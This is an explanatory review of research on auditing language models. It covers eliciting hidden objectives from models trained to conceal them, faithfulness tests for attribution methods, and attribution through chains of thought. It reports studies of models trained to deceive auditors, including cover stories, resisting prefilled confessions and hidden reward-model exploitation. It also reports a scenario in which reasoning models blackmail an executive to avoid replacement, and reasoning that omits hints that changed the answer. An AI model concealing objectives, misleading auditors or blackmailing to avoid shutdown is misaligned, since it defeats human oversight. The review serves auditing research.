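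A failed prefill doesn't always look like a failure. An auditor who saw the model fluently complete the sentence with "secret", the wrong word, could take it for the answer.

### From hidden facts to hidden objectives

An objective is harder to find than a word or a gender because the auditor doesn't have a short list of possible answers. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the reward models used in its training, and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. Prefilling gave partial hints about the objective. The same study also introduced user-persona sampling.

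Human teams can't repeat such a test once they know the answer, and one model is a small sample. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models and an automated investigator. Each model is a copy of Llama 3.3 70B fine-tuned to show one of 14 behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Each behaviour has four versions, which differ in how the model learned it and how it was trained not to confess.

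The investigator was an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and set the model's system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. In most conditions it also had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten predictions about the hidden behaviour, and a judge model counted the run as a success if any prediction was right. Each tool had 896 runs, 16 per model.

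| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| User-persona sampling, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefill, with a helper | 51.6% |
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user-persona sampling or prefill, without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

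In text completion, the model continues a passage without user or assistant markers. The helper is a second language model that writes many varied prompts for a tool, runs them all and returns the results to the agent. None of the three sampling tools was better than chat without the helper, but prefilling added 16 percentage points with it.

None of the 13 conditions had a helper write ordinary questions for the model, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from prefilling and how much from having another model write many varied prompts. The Petri condition is the closest comparison, because Petri also holds many conversations with the model. But its standard instructions mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, which few of the planted behaviours involve.

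The scoring is also lenient, because an agent could give nine wrong answers and still succeed with the tenth. The table measures how often an investigation's list includes the right answer, not how reliable each item on the list is.

### Training against confession

Before concealment training, the models often confessed when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues used an automated attacker to find questions and prefills that produced confessions, then had another model rewrite the replies to remove the revealing parts. The milder treatment trained the models on the rewritten replies. The stronger one, which used a method called KTO, also trained them on the original confessions as examples of what to avoid.

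The secret-keeping models learned to conceal mainly from refusals of direct requests, while the AuditBench models were also trained to resist prefills. Prefilling may have done so well on the user's gender partly because the secret-keeping models weren't trained to resist it. The two tests differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

How a model learned its behaviour mattered even more. Half of the models learned from example conversations, and half from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. On the models trained on documents, text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6% of runs after the milder treatment and 82.6% after the stronger one. On the models trained on conversations, the sampling tools helped modestly after the milder treatment and hardly at all after the stronger one, when nine of the twelve tools did worse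 than chat alone and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

Text completion probably has an unfair advantage on models trained on documents. These models learned about their behaviour from plain text, so when they continue plain text they may reproduce something close to what they read. This is a legitimate way to discover a behaviour, but it tells us little about a model that learned an objective by practising it.

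The white-box tools had a similar but smaller effect. For models trained on documents, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% after the milder treatment. After the stronger treatment, they lowered it by 3.5 percentage points for models trained on documents and 3.8 for those trained on conversations.

The logit lens gave little benefit on any kind of model. The agent received layer 50 readings from 50 generic prompts, limited to positions where the reading differed strongly from the final output. If a behaviour appears only in discussions of AI regulation, the model may not represent it when processing a generic prompt.

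Sheshadri and colleagues point out that nobody knows which of these training methods best resembles how a future model might acquire a hidden objective. A tool that works only on models trained on documents could give an auditor false confidence.

### Evidence that an agent doesn't use

During development, Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether each tool's output contained useful information about the hidden behaviour. Some tools passed this test but didn't help the agent, a difference they call the tool-to-agent gap.

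One cause is that agents didn't use the tools, or used them badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. Agents with the plain prefill tool often wrote openings that the model would have produced anyway, which defeats the purpose. The result of about 35% for plain prefilling therefore depends partly on the agent's skill, as well as on the method. A person who understood why prefills work might do better.

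Tools also distracted the agent. With Petri's summaries, it found that the model deferred to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone. But it found a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60. Agents that read the summaries put about a third as many questions of their own to the model, and half of these agents used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Steering the activations towards honesty caused a different problem, because it often made the models confess to faults they didn't have.

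The agents sometimes had relevant evidence but still formed the wrong hypothesis. For the model that writes code to pass specific tests, a sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests. The agents then asked generic questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model that grew increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agents mistook this for flattery.

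When an agent did follow up on a clue, the improvement could be large. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. With chat alone, the agent rarely discovered this, and no white-box tool helped. With user-persona sampling and a helper, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model responded to people from different AI companies. It identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the version trained on conversations, both after the milder treatment.

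The trigger for that behaviour is part of the prompt, so gradient attribution might find it. But the auditor would first need a prompt in which the user mentions working at Anthropic, and would have no reason to write one before suspecting that the user's employer was the trigger. User-persona sampling led the auditor to suspect this, and a counterfactual edit of the user's employer then confirmed it.

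Interpretability tools also helped. With chat alone, the agent identified one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with activation oracles. It succeeded in 15 when it used prefilling with a helper, so the white-box tools weren't necessary here.

### Knowledge that no researcher planted

All of these secrets came from fine-tuning designed for an experiment, which may have affected the results, as it seems to have done with the secret word. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) instead studied models whose developers had trained them to avoid certain subjects. Alibaba's Qwen3 models often refuse to answer questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, or answer them falsely. But they occasionally answer correctly,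 which is evidence that they know the facts.

The test had 90 questions on 12 subjects. For ground truth, the researchers collected more than 1,500 facts from repeated answers by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and checked them with another model. They then sampled ten replies to each question under each method and had a judge model record which facts each reply mentioned or contradicted.

Prefilling the assistant's reply and completing plain text each reduced refusals and increased the number of true facts. User-persona sampling did not stand out in the same way. Plain text completion produced the most facts, partly because its outputs were much longer. It was also among the most reliable methods overall, as were showing the model examples of truthful answers and fine-tuning it for honesty on unrelated subjects. The strongest methods also worked on larger models, including DeepSeek-R1.

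No method eliminated false answers. On the smaller of the two Qwen models, prefilling the assistant's reply increased the number of lies. Text completion also produced false statements, often presented as what a censored model would say. A method can get a model to answer without making the answers true, so an auditor has to check their accuracy separately.

This study makes it less likely that prefilling works only on artificial secrets. But an auditor can check a model's answers about the history of Tiananmen Square against other sources. If a prefill makes a model state an objective, there may be no outside record to compare it with. In that case, the auditor has to look for the behaviour that the objective predicts, as the agent did with the feedback to Anthropic researchers.

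### Training a model to report its objective

An auditor who can fine-tune a model can try to change how it answers questions about itself. For *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations, none of which involved a hidden objective. In each, the model answered a factual question, correctly or incorrectly, and then said truthfully whether its answer had been right.

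They then gave the model long tasks with an objective in the system prompt and told it to keep the objective confidential. In one task, it had to book travel for a conference and secretly use only American Airlines, although this cost far more. Afterwards the researchers questioned the model about its objectives. They divided each objective into three details and counted a detail as recovered if it appeared in at least five of ten interrogations.

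| Method | Details recovered, range over four tasks |
|---|---|
| Questions to the original model | 0% |
| Questions after a prefilled confession | 0% |
| Questions after training to admit errors | 28–100% |

The 0% for prefilling comes from a weaker kind of prefill than the other studies used. OpenAI's interface doesn't let users write the opening of a reply, so Li and colleagues inserted a finished reply in which the model appeared to admit having a secret objective, then asked their next question. The model could still begin its next reply with a denial. The comparison shows that an inserted confession isn't enough, but it doesn't show whether training works better than a prefilled opening.

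The study also measured how often models without a secret objective claimed to have one. After the training, they did so 0–1% of the time, and the average F1 for detecting an objective was 0.98. AuditBench has no comparable false-alarm rate because all of its models had something to find.

Li and colleagues also gave the model an innocent cover story to use if it was caught. On one task, when the model was questioned after a prefilled confession, it gave the cover story 72% of the time. So a prefill can get a model to admit that it is hiding something but still lead the auditor to the wrong objective. The trained model used the cover story in 10–32% of interrogations, and on three of the four tasks it revealed as much about the real objective as it had without a cover story.

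These objectives were written in the system prompt, so the results don't show that the same training would make a model report an objective stored only in its weights.

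## Do gradient scores survive deletion tests on ordinary models?

An ordinary model has no planted rule or objective, so researchers can't check an attribution against a known answer. Instead, they usually run deletion tests, in which they remove either the words a method ranks highest or all the other words, and measure how much the model's output changes.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

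Let R be the highest-ranked words, P(x) the probability of the model's original answer given the full text x, and P(∅) the probability of that answer when the text is empty. Two measures are common:

comprehensiveness = P(x) − P(x without R)

sufficiency = [P(R alone) − P(∅)] / [P(x) − P(∅)]

Comprehensiveness is high if the answer becomes much less likely without R, and sufficiency is high if R alone keeps it almost as likely. This formula for sufficiency comes from *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026), which illustrates it with the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". A model gives the label "positive" a probability of 0.78 for the whole phrase, 0.72 for "gorgeous seductive" and 0.50 for no text. Compared with no text, the two words raise the probability by 0.22 and the whole phrase raises it by 0.28, so the sufficiency of the two words is 0.22 / 0.28, or 0.79.

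Suppose that deleting the same two words leaves "a witty movie" and the probability is then 0.74. Their comprehensiveness is only 0.04, because "witty" also signals a good review. Redundant evidence tends to produce this pattern. A rule that accepts only cars that are both used and cheap would produce the opposite pattern for the condition field. Deleting the condition could change the answer, but the condition alone would not be enough for a yes. A correct attribution can therefore score well on one measure and badly on the other.

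### When a method keeps more of the text

Deleting words can leave fragments unlike anything in the model's training data. A test from 2024 tries to soften this by removing words at random, with probabilities set by the attribution scores. In its sufficiency version, a word with a score of 0.8 stays 80% of the time, and otherwise zeros replace its embedding. The test then compares the model's output probabilities before and after, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If D is the distance after the random removal and D₀ the distance when every embedding is zero, then

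soft sufficiency = max(0, D₀ − D) / D₀

The comprehensiveness version removes a word with a probability equal to its score, and reports D / D₀.

The test is flawed because the scores determine how much of the text stays as well as which words stay. If two methods rank ten words in the same order, but the first method's scores average 0.1 and the second's average 0.5, the test keeps about one word for the first and five for the second. The output is usually closer to the original when more of the text is left.

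Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, measured the effect on film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B. Plain gradients kept an average of 21 words and had a soft sufficiency of 0.087. Random scores kept 80 words and reached 0.132, so under this test they counted as a better explanation than attention, integrated gradients and every other established method in the comparison.

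Their correction raises all of a method's scores to a single power, chosen so that every method keeps the same share of the text. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.4 keep an average of 65% of two words. Squaring the scores gives 0.81 and 0.16, which keeps about 49% without changing how the words rank. They repeat the test for target shares from 5% to 95% and report the area under the resulting curve.

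The table shows the corrected averages for Llama 3.1 70B over five datasets. Attention here means how much the last position attends to each word. Value Zeroing replaces a token's internal representation with zeros and measures the effect. Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method.

| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.619 | 0.416 |
| Plain gradient | 0.603 | 0.385 |
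| Integrated gradients | 0.601 | 0.366 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.593 | 0.378 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.593 | 0.420 |
| Random scores | 0.510 | 0.377 |

All the methods clearly beat random scores on sufficiency. On comprehensiveness, plain gradients were barely ahead of random scores and integrated gradients were slightly behind. The two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, gave conflicting results when plain gradients were compared with attention. Plain gradients averaged 0.878 on comprehensiveness for one model, against 0.768 for attention, but 0.490 for the other, against 0.507. The lead on the first model comes entirely from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage. On the other four datasets, plain gradients were slightly behind attention.

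Most methods also beat random scores only when the target share was above about half of the text. This is discouraging for an auditor, who wants a short list of decisive words. Huang and Chan don't know whether the models need a lot of context for these tasks or the methods rank the top words incorrectly.

### Where gradients beat attention

Huang and Chan also ran an ordinary deletion test on the smaller models. They removed 5% of the tokens at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and recorded how often the model's answer had flipped. The table gives the area under the curve, roughly the average share of flipped answers over the whole process, so higher is better.

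| Task and model | Attention | Plain gradient | Value Zeroing | Grad-ELLM | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews, Llama | 0.257 | 0.168 | 0.262 | 0.215 | 0.177 |
| Long film reviews, Mistral | 0.272 | 0.190 | 0.242 | 0.230 | 0.189 |
| Short film reviews, Llama | 0.331 | 0.274 | 0.346 | 0.325 | 0.287 |
| Short film reviews, Mistral | 0.355 | 0.283 | 0.349 | 0.317 | 0.290 |
| BoolQ, Llama | 0.239 | 0.296 | 0.249 | 0.267 | 0.229 |
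| BoolQ, Mistral | 0.278 | 0.306 | 0.258 | 0.266 | 0.234 |

On film reviews, removing the words with the largest gradients flipped answers no faster than removing random words. On BoolQ, plain gradients beat attention, Value Zeroing and Grad-ELLM on both models. The results may differ because a BoolQ answer can depend on one statement in the passage, while a review usually repeats its opinion in many words, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

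Gradients did better when Huang and Chan reversed the process and added words back in order of importance. On the long reviews, Llama's answer differed from its original answer 14% of the time on average with plain gradients, compared with 17% with random scores and 8% with attention. So the gradient's top words carried some information about the reviews, even though the model could give the same answers without them.

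### Grad-ELLM

Grad-ELLM combines gradients with attention. At each layer, attention gives the last position a weighted sum of vectors from the earlier tokens. If token i supplies the vector v_i with weight λ_i, and w is the gradient of the next word's logit with respect to the sum, the token's score at that layer is

H_i = max(0, λ_i × (w · v_i))

With w = (3, −2), v_i = (2, 1) and λ_i = 0.5, the score is 0.5 × (6 − 2) = 2. This is gradient times input, applied to what the token contributes through attention. The method then sums the scores over several layers. It replaces the model's attention weights with a flatter version that gives more tokens a substantial score.

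In one long negative review, Grad-ELLM highlighted the phrase "very little positive", while other methods tended to highlight only "positive". But Grad-ELLM sets negative contributions to zero, so an auditor wouldn't see which words counted against the answer.

Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness on all three models, though its lead over attention on the 70B model was only 0.004. Some of Grad-ELLM's advantage may come from tuning. For each dataset and model, Huang and Chan added up whichever number of layers did best on these same measures, but they ran most of the other methods with default settings.

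### The choice of replacement

Basu and Chakraborty found that a method's result can also depend on what replaces the deleted words. They tested attention and gradients on seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English tasks, using 500 examples per task. For each example, they kept the 20% of tokens that a method ranked highest and computed the sufficiency score. They did the same for 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The method's win rate is the share of random sets it beat, so 50% is chance. Comparing sets of equal size also avoids the problem Huang and Chan identified.

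They removed the other 80% of tokens either by deleting them or by replacing them with words from other examples, leaving out words that would suggest a particular label. In the film example, replacement turns "gorgeous seductive" into "gorgeous a seductive an". The probability of "positive" falls from 0.72 to 0.61, sufficiency falls from 0.79 to 0.39, and the win rate falls from 92% to 68%, although the attribution hasn't changed.

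Averaging their win rates over the seven models gives these percentages:

| Task | Attention, deletion | Attention, replacement | Gradient, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 57 | 53 | 47 |
| Long film reviews | 69 | 74 | 65 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 73 | 66 | 59 |
| Topic of a news story | 56 | 54 | 49 |

When words were deleted, gradients beat attention in only 3 of the 28 combinations of model and task. One of the three was the best result in the English tests. On the sentence-pair task, the gradients of Llama 3.1 8B won 97% of the time, and 90% when other words replaced the deleted ones.

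The averages hide some large differences between deletion and replacement. With Llama 3.2 3B on the sentence-pair task, attention's win rate was 86% under deletion and 43% under replacement, while the gradient's stayed at about 83–84%. A researcher would rate the two methods about equal using only deletion but strongly prefer gradients using only replacement. In five of the 28 combinations, changing the removal method moved attention's win rate across 55%, the threshold for positive evidence.

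Long reviews usually had higher win rates under replacement. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long text damages it too much for the original prediction to hold up well. But the replacement words may add evidence of their own. A third option, putting a placeholder token in each gap, can be much worse. For GPT-2 on short reviews, it reduced attention's win rate from 60% to 13%.

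The result also depends on how many tokens the test keeps. When GPT-2 classified German reviews, gradients beat attention 55% to 47% if the test kept the top 10% of tokens, but lost 42% to 67% if it kept half.

### Worse than random words

Of the 56 deletion results, 18 were below 50%, and 14 of those were for gradients. Some were too close to 50% to mean much, such as the 49.6% for one model's gradients on news topics. Others were clearly worse than chance. DeepSeek's gradients, for example, won only 39% of the time on news topics.

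Basu and Chakraborty found that in these cases gradients often ranked function words at the start of a sentence highest. In one film review, gradient scores selected "a" but not "gorgeous", "witty" or "seductive", and the selection did worse on the deletion test than all 50 random sets. This may be the same problem Liu and colleagues noticed, where tokens at the start of a prompt can score high just because attention concentrates on them. An auditor can check for it by testing whether the same opening words rank highest across many unrelated prompts.

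A low win rate can be due to the model rather than the attribution method. GPT-2's gradients won 30% of the time on the sentence-pair task, but in a separate test of prompt wordings, GPT-2 answered only 31–34% of those questions correctly, and guessing among the three possible answers would give 33%. If a model is guessing, there may be no relevant words to find. Changing the prompt's wording moved the gradient's win rate from 15% to 69%.

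People's judgements can't replace the missing ground truth. On three models, Basu and Chakraborty compared win rates with how well the highest-ranked words matched the words that people had marked as important, and every correlation was below 0.04 in absolute value. The highest-ranked words can therefore look sensible to a reader and still preserve the model's answer no better than random words.

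### Models trained to handle missing words

If missing words are a problem because models seldom see them in training, one remedy is to train a model on texts with gaps. Guide Labs did this with Steerling-8B, described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). During training, a mask token replaces a random share of the words, from none to all, and the model learns to restore the missing words. Madsen and colleagues argue that the model therefore has a learned representation of "no information at this position", so that masking a word in a test doesn't produce an unfamiliar input.

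This addresses the strangeness of the input, but not redundancy. It also doesn't help an auditor whose model was trained differently, and the models compared above all predict the next word from intact text.

### Gradients against deletion-based methods

Deletion tests tend to favour methods that work by deletion. If a test removes one word and measures how far the probability of the answer falls, no method can beat leave-one-out, which removes each part of the prompt in turn and so has already made that measurement for every word. Huang and Chan acknowledge that Value Zeroing should in theory be the upper bound when a test measures the change in probability. They counted flipped answers instead, which weakens the advantage, and plain gradients beat Value Zeroing on BoolQ. This is stronger evidence for gradients than a win over attention would be, because the test was, if anything, biased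 against gradients.

The main advantage of gradients on long prompts is speed. In Huang and Chan's tests with Llama 3.1 8B on the long film reviews, Value Zeroing took 45.2 seconds per review, compared with 0.63 seconds for plain gradients and 0.32 for Grad-ELLM. The gap grows with length because Value Zeroing needs more forward passes for a longer text.

Deletion-based methods can use fewer model calls by working with larger units of text. Monteiro Paes and colleagues score paragraphs first, then score sentences, phrases or words only within the paragraphs that matter most. For a document with 50 paragraphs of ten sentences each, removing every sentence in turn would take 501 calls, including one for the original. Scoring the paragraphs and then the sentences in the top three would take 81. However, if two paragraphs state the same fact, removing either one alone may change nothing, in which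 case neither will reach the second stage. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared their method with other deletion-based methods and with models' own explanations, but not with gradients, so their results don't show whether their method or gradients would find a decisive passage more often.

Learning the scores in advance also saves calls. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) train a small model on the prompts and replies of a black-box service. The model learns which prompt sentences go with which reply sentences, and can then score a new prompt without calling the service. But the researchers describe the scores as observational, not causal. A prompt sentence on the same subject as the reply could score high even if the reply would have been the same without it, so an auditor would still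 need to edit the sentence and sample again.

Planting the decisive passage is a better way to compare methods on long prompts. ContextCite's success at finding hidden malicious instructions is easier to interpret than a deletion score, because the researchers knew which text they had planted.

### Memory or supplied text

A language model given a document may answer from the document or from what it learned in training. If both contain the same fact, the answers can be identical. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) looked inside models for signs of which source they had used, and found that the logit lens did well at this and gradients did badly.

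They took 250 Wikipedia passages. Half were old enough to be in the models' training data, and half dated from after early 2018 and served as unseen text. Each model continued the text once with the passage in its prompt and once without. A simple classifier then used one number per layer to try to tell the two kinds of passage apart. The table gives its AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. The last column shows the method Yu and colleagues propose, which measures how far the passage shifts the model's internal vectors in a particular direction.

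| Model | Gradient norm | Logit lens | Attention to the passage | Shift in a chosen direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.500 | 0.831 | 0.784 | 0.957 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.500 | 0.792 | 0.846 | 0.825 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.500 | 0.953 | 0.825 | 0.948 |
| Average | 0.500 | 0.859 | 0.818 | 0.910 |

The gradient norm in this table is ‖∂L/∂h_ℓ‖, the length of the gradient of the model's loss L with respect to its internal vector h after layer ℓ. Zhong and colleagues tested input attribution, which scores every token. The gradient norm scores every layer instead, so it can't show whether the answer was more sensitive to the passage or to the rest of the prompt. A closer test of input attribution would compare the scores of the passage's tokens with those of the prompt's other tokens.

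Getting exactly 0.500 on all three models is also suspicious. With 250 passages, an uninformative measure would usually miss 0.5 by a few hundredths. Three exact results would be easier to explain if the measure had the same value for every passage, perhaps because of a calculation error. Yu and colleagues conclude from this result that the gradient norm carries no information about training data, but don't investigate why it was exactly at chance.

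The logit lens suits this question better because the source of an answer isn't a part of the prompt. The lens measure decodes each layer with and without the passage, then computes the KL divergence between the two sets of word probabilities to show how much the passage changes the prediction at that layer. The pattern of changes might differ if the model already knows the passage. This is a counterfactual edit whose effect is measured at every layer instead of only at the output. The extra measurements seem to help, since comparing only the generated texts and the final word probabilities gave an average AUROC of 0.579 across nine models.

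But the experiment doesn't identify which source a model used for each answer. Its labels record only whether a passage was probably in the training data, and as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, a model can read a passage from the prompt even if that passage was in its training data. The two groups of passages also come from different periods, so a classifier might pick up differences in subject. When they matched the passages by topic, the AUROC of their own method changed by at most 0.06, but they don't report this check for the logit lens. On MIMIR, another benchmark of seen and unseen texts, their method's AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.55. The logit lens result is therefore promising evidence that the lens can detect familiar text, but weaker evidence that it can detect reliance on memory.

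### What a deletion test can establish

A deletion test is a counterfactual edit applied to many words at once. If removing ten words changes a model's answer, the answer depends on at least some part of that edit, whichever method chose the words, and we can conclude this without ground truth. The changed answer doesn't show that all ten words mattered, or that their content mattered more than the damage to the sentence. Removing random sets of ten words, or replacing the words instead of deleting them, helps separate the effect of the content from the effect of the damage.

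If deleting words doesn't change the answer, they may still have contributed to it, because other words may have made up for their absence. The test therefore can't show that an attribution has found everything relevant, but it can count against one. If a method's top words do no better than random ones on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness, under more than one way of removing words, there is little reason to rely on its ranking for that model and task.

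Deletion tests are weaker evidence about which method is best in general. Gradients looked good on the planted car models and often poor on film reviews, but the tests differed. The car auditor received scores totalled over whole fields and averaged over ten prompts. Basu and Chakraborty tested individual tokens in one text at a time, where a single high-scoring "a" can displace a useful word. Where the prompt allows it, an auditor using gradients on an ordinary model would do better to group tokens into fields or sentences and average over similar prompts.

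Researchers could also use planted models, whose rules are known, to check which version of the deletion test gives the highest scores to methods that identify the right fields. Even on these models, deleting a field could give misleading results, because the car models were never trained on descriptions with a missing field. Changing "used" to "new" tests the same dependence while keeping the prompt in a familiar form.

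## What changes when the model reasons before answering?

Many current models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. An auditor then has two texts to consider, the prompt and the reasoning, and the second depends on the first. If x is the prompt, c the reasoning and y the answer, then

P(y | x) = Σ_c P(c | x) × P(y | x, c)

where the sum covers every reasoning text the model could write. A field in the prompt can therefore affect the answer in two ways. It can change what the model concludes from a given reasoning text, or it can change which text the model writes.

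### Influence that passes through the text

Suppose the model in the car example reasons before answering. It writes "this car has already lost most of its value" 90% of the time when the car is used and 10% of the time when the car is new. Regardless of the prompt, it then answers yes 95% of the time if it wrote that sentence and 5% of the time if it didn't. It therefore approves 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86% of used cars and 14% of new cars, a difference of 72 percentage points.

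Changing only "used" to "new" in the prompt, while keeping the sentence, leaves the approval rate at 95%. With the reasoning held fixed, the gradient of the final logit difference with respect to the word "used" is zero, and gradient attribution assigns the whole effect to the sentence.

The backward pass follows information from the prompt through the model's internal vectors at the reasoning positions. But the model sampled each word of the reasoning, and sampling is not differentiable. The gradient therefore leaves out the prompt's influence on what the model wrote, which in this example is the only influence the prompt had.

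### Chaining attributions through the text

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) proposes CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations), a method that traces influence back through the reasoning. CAGE uses any ordinary attribution method to score how much each earlier sentence, in the prompt or the reasoning, influenced each generated sentence. It then sets negative scores to zero and divides the scores for each generated sentence by their sum, so they add up to 1. These numbers are the weights of a graph whose arrows run from earlier sentences to later ones.

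Suppose the weights for the car decision are as follows:

| Influence on | Condition | Price | Reasoning sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning sentence | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| Answer | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Direct attribution would read only the last row and rank price above condition. CAGE multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the paths. Condition gets 0 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and price gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. If A is the matrix of all the weights and I the identity matrix, the total influences are

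Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where A covers paths of one step, A² paths of two steps, and so on.

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with direct attribution on two question sets, one that requires several steps of reasoning over a passage and one that requires listing some of the facts in the prompt. They used two models, five underlying methods and two deletion measures, for a total of 40 comparisons. CAGE scored better in all of them, by 11% on average and 30% at most. The table shows one of the measures for three of the methods on the multi-step questions. Lower scores are better.

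| Underlying method | Llama 3 8B, direct | Llama 3 8B, CAGE | Qwen3 8B, direct | Qwen3 8B, CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.474 | 0.412 | 0.395 | 0.361 |
| Attention times integrated gradients | 0.470 | 0.418 | 0.383 | 0.369 |
| Replacing sentences | 0.341 | 0.307 | 0.305 | 0.230 |

The 40 wins are not independent, since the two measures use the same deletions and the methods share the same examples. But the results very consistently favour CAGE, which also won all 40 comparisons on a set of arithmetic problems. The choice of underlying method mattered more than the graph did. Replacing sentences without CAGE did better than integrated gradients with CAGE, although deletion tests tend to favour methods like sentence replacement.

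The researchers also knew which sentences in the arithmetic problems were relevant, because they had inserted the irrelevant ones. They measured the share of relevant sentences that received roughly equal credit. CAGE improved this share in 17 of 20 comparisons, and the three losses were small and all came from gradient-based methods. The best score overall was 0.635, so more than a third of the relevant sentences still got too much or too little credit.

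CAGE cannot show that a field counted against the answer, because it discards negative scores. It always distributes the full credit, even if the prompt barely mattered. It can also credit a field that affected only the wording of the reasoning. If the model had written "this white car has already lost most of its value", the colour would get some credit because it influenced that sentence, which in turn influenced the answer.

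Newer methods address parts of this problem. *DeltaTrace* (2026) blanks out chosen words in the prompt, keeps the response fixed, and divides the change in the response's score into positive and negative contributions. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which covers models that take images as well as text, counts the input's direct influence on the answer and its influence through the reasoning. All of these methods explain only the text that the model wrote. To find out what it would have written with a different input, an auditor has to change the input and generate a new response.

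### Resampling from a sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, cut the reasoning just before a sentence and had the model continue 100 times. They did the same just after the sentence, then compared the answers. If the model replaces a sentence with a paraphrase of itself, the comparison reveals little, so they kept only the continuations whose first sentence had a different meaning. The importance of sentence S is the KL divergence between the two sets of answers:

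importance(S) = KL(answers without S ‖ answers with S)

They applied this to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and ten hard mathematics problems that it solved 25–75% of the time, with one correct and one incorrect reasoning text per problem. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step mattered more than sentences that did a calculation.

The researchers got a different result with a method that takes less compute. When they interrupted the reasoning and prefilled "Therefore, the final answer is", calculations appeared to matter most. This method underestimates the effect of early sentences because it stops the model before it can act on them. If a plan reliably leads to a calculation, and the calculation to the answer, the forced answer changes only after the model has written the calculation, even though the plan determined what the model would calculate.

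### Why one reasoning text is a poor guide

A model can sample many different reasoning texts for the same prompt. A sentence in one of them may be rare in the others, or so common that the model writes it again later if someone removes it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how many times they had to resample before a sentence's content stayed out of the text, and then how much the answer changed.

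Macar and colleagues used a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant faces replacement and has emails showing that the executive responsible is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 reasoning texts that ended in blackmail. Some contained statements that read like a motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These statements disappeared after about one to four rounds of resampling, and removing them hardly changed how often the model resorted to blackmail. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. The researchers don't regard this as proof that self-preservation plays no role, because a motive could act inside the model without appearing in the text.

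The researchers also tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concern. Sentences written by hand or copied from other reasoning texts changed the outcome very little. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. So if an auditor edits the reasoning by hand and sees no change, this may show only that the model ignored an odd sentence.

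### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

A simpler test checks whether the reasoning mentions an input known to have changed the answer. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D". If the hint changes the model's answer to D, the researcher checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

The best-known results come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025). When hints had influenced the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, as reported in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). These rates are low, but models that don't reason at length seem to do worse. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that three reasoning models described such hints much more reliably than models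 such as GPT-4o.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model family predicted the rate better than model size did. A keyword search found acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who sees only the answer misses most of it. Rates from different studies should be compared with caution, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

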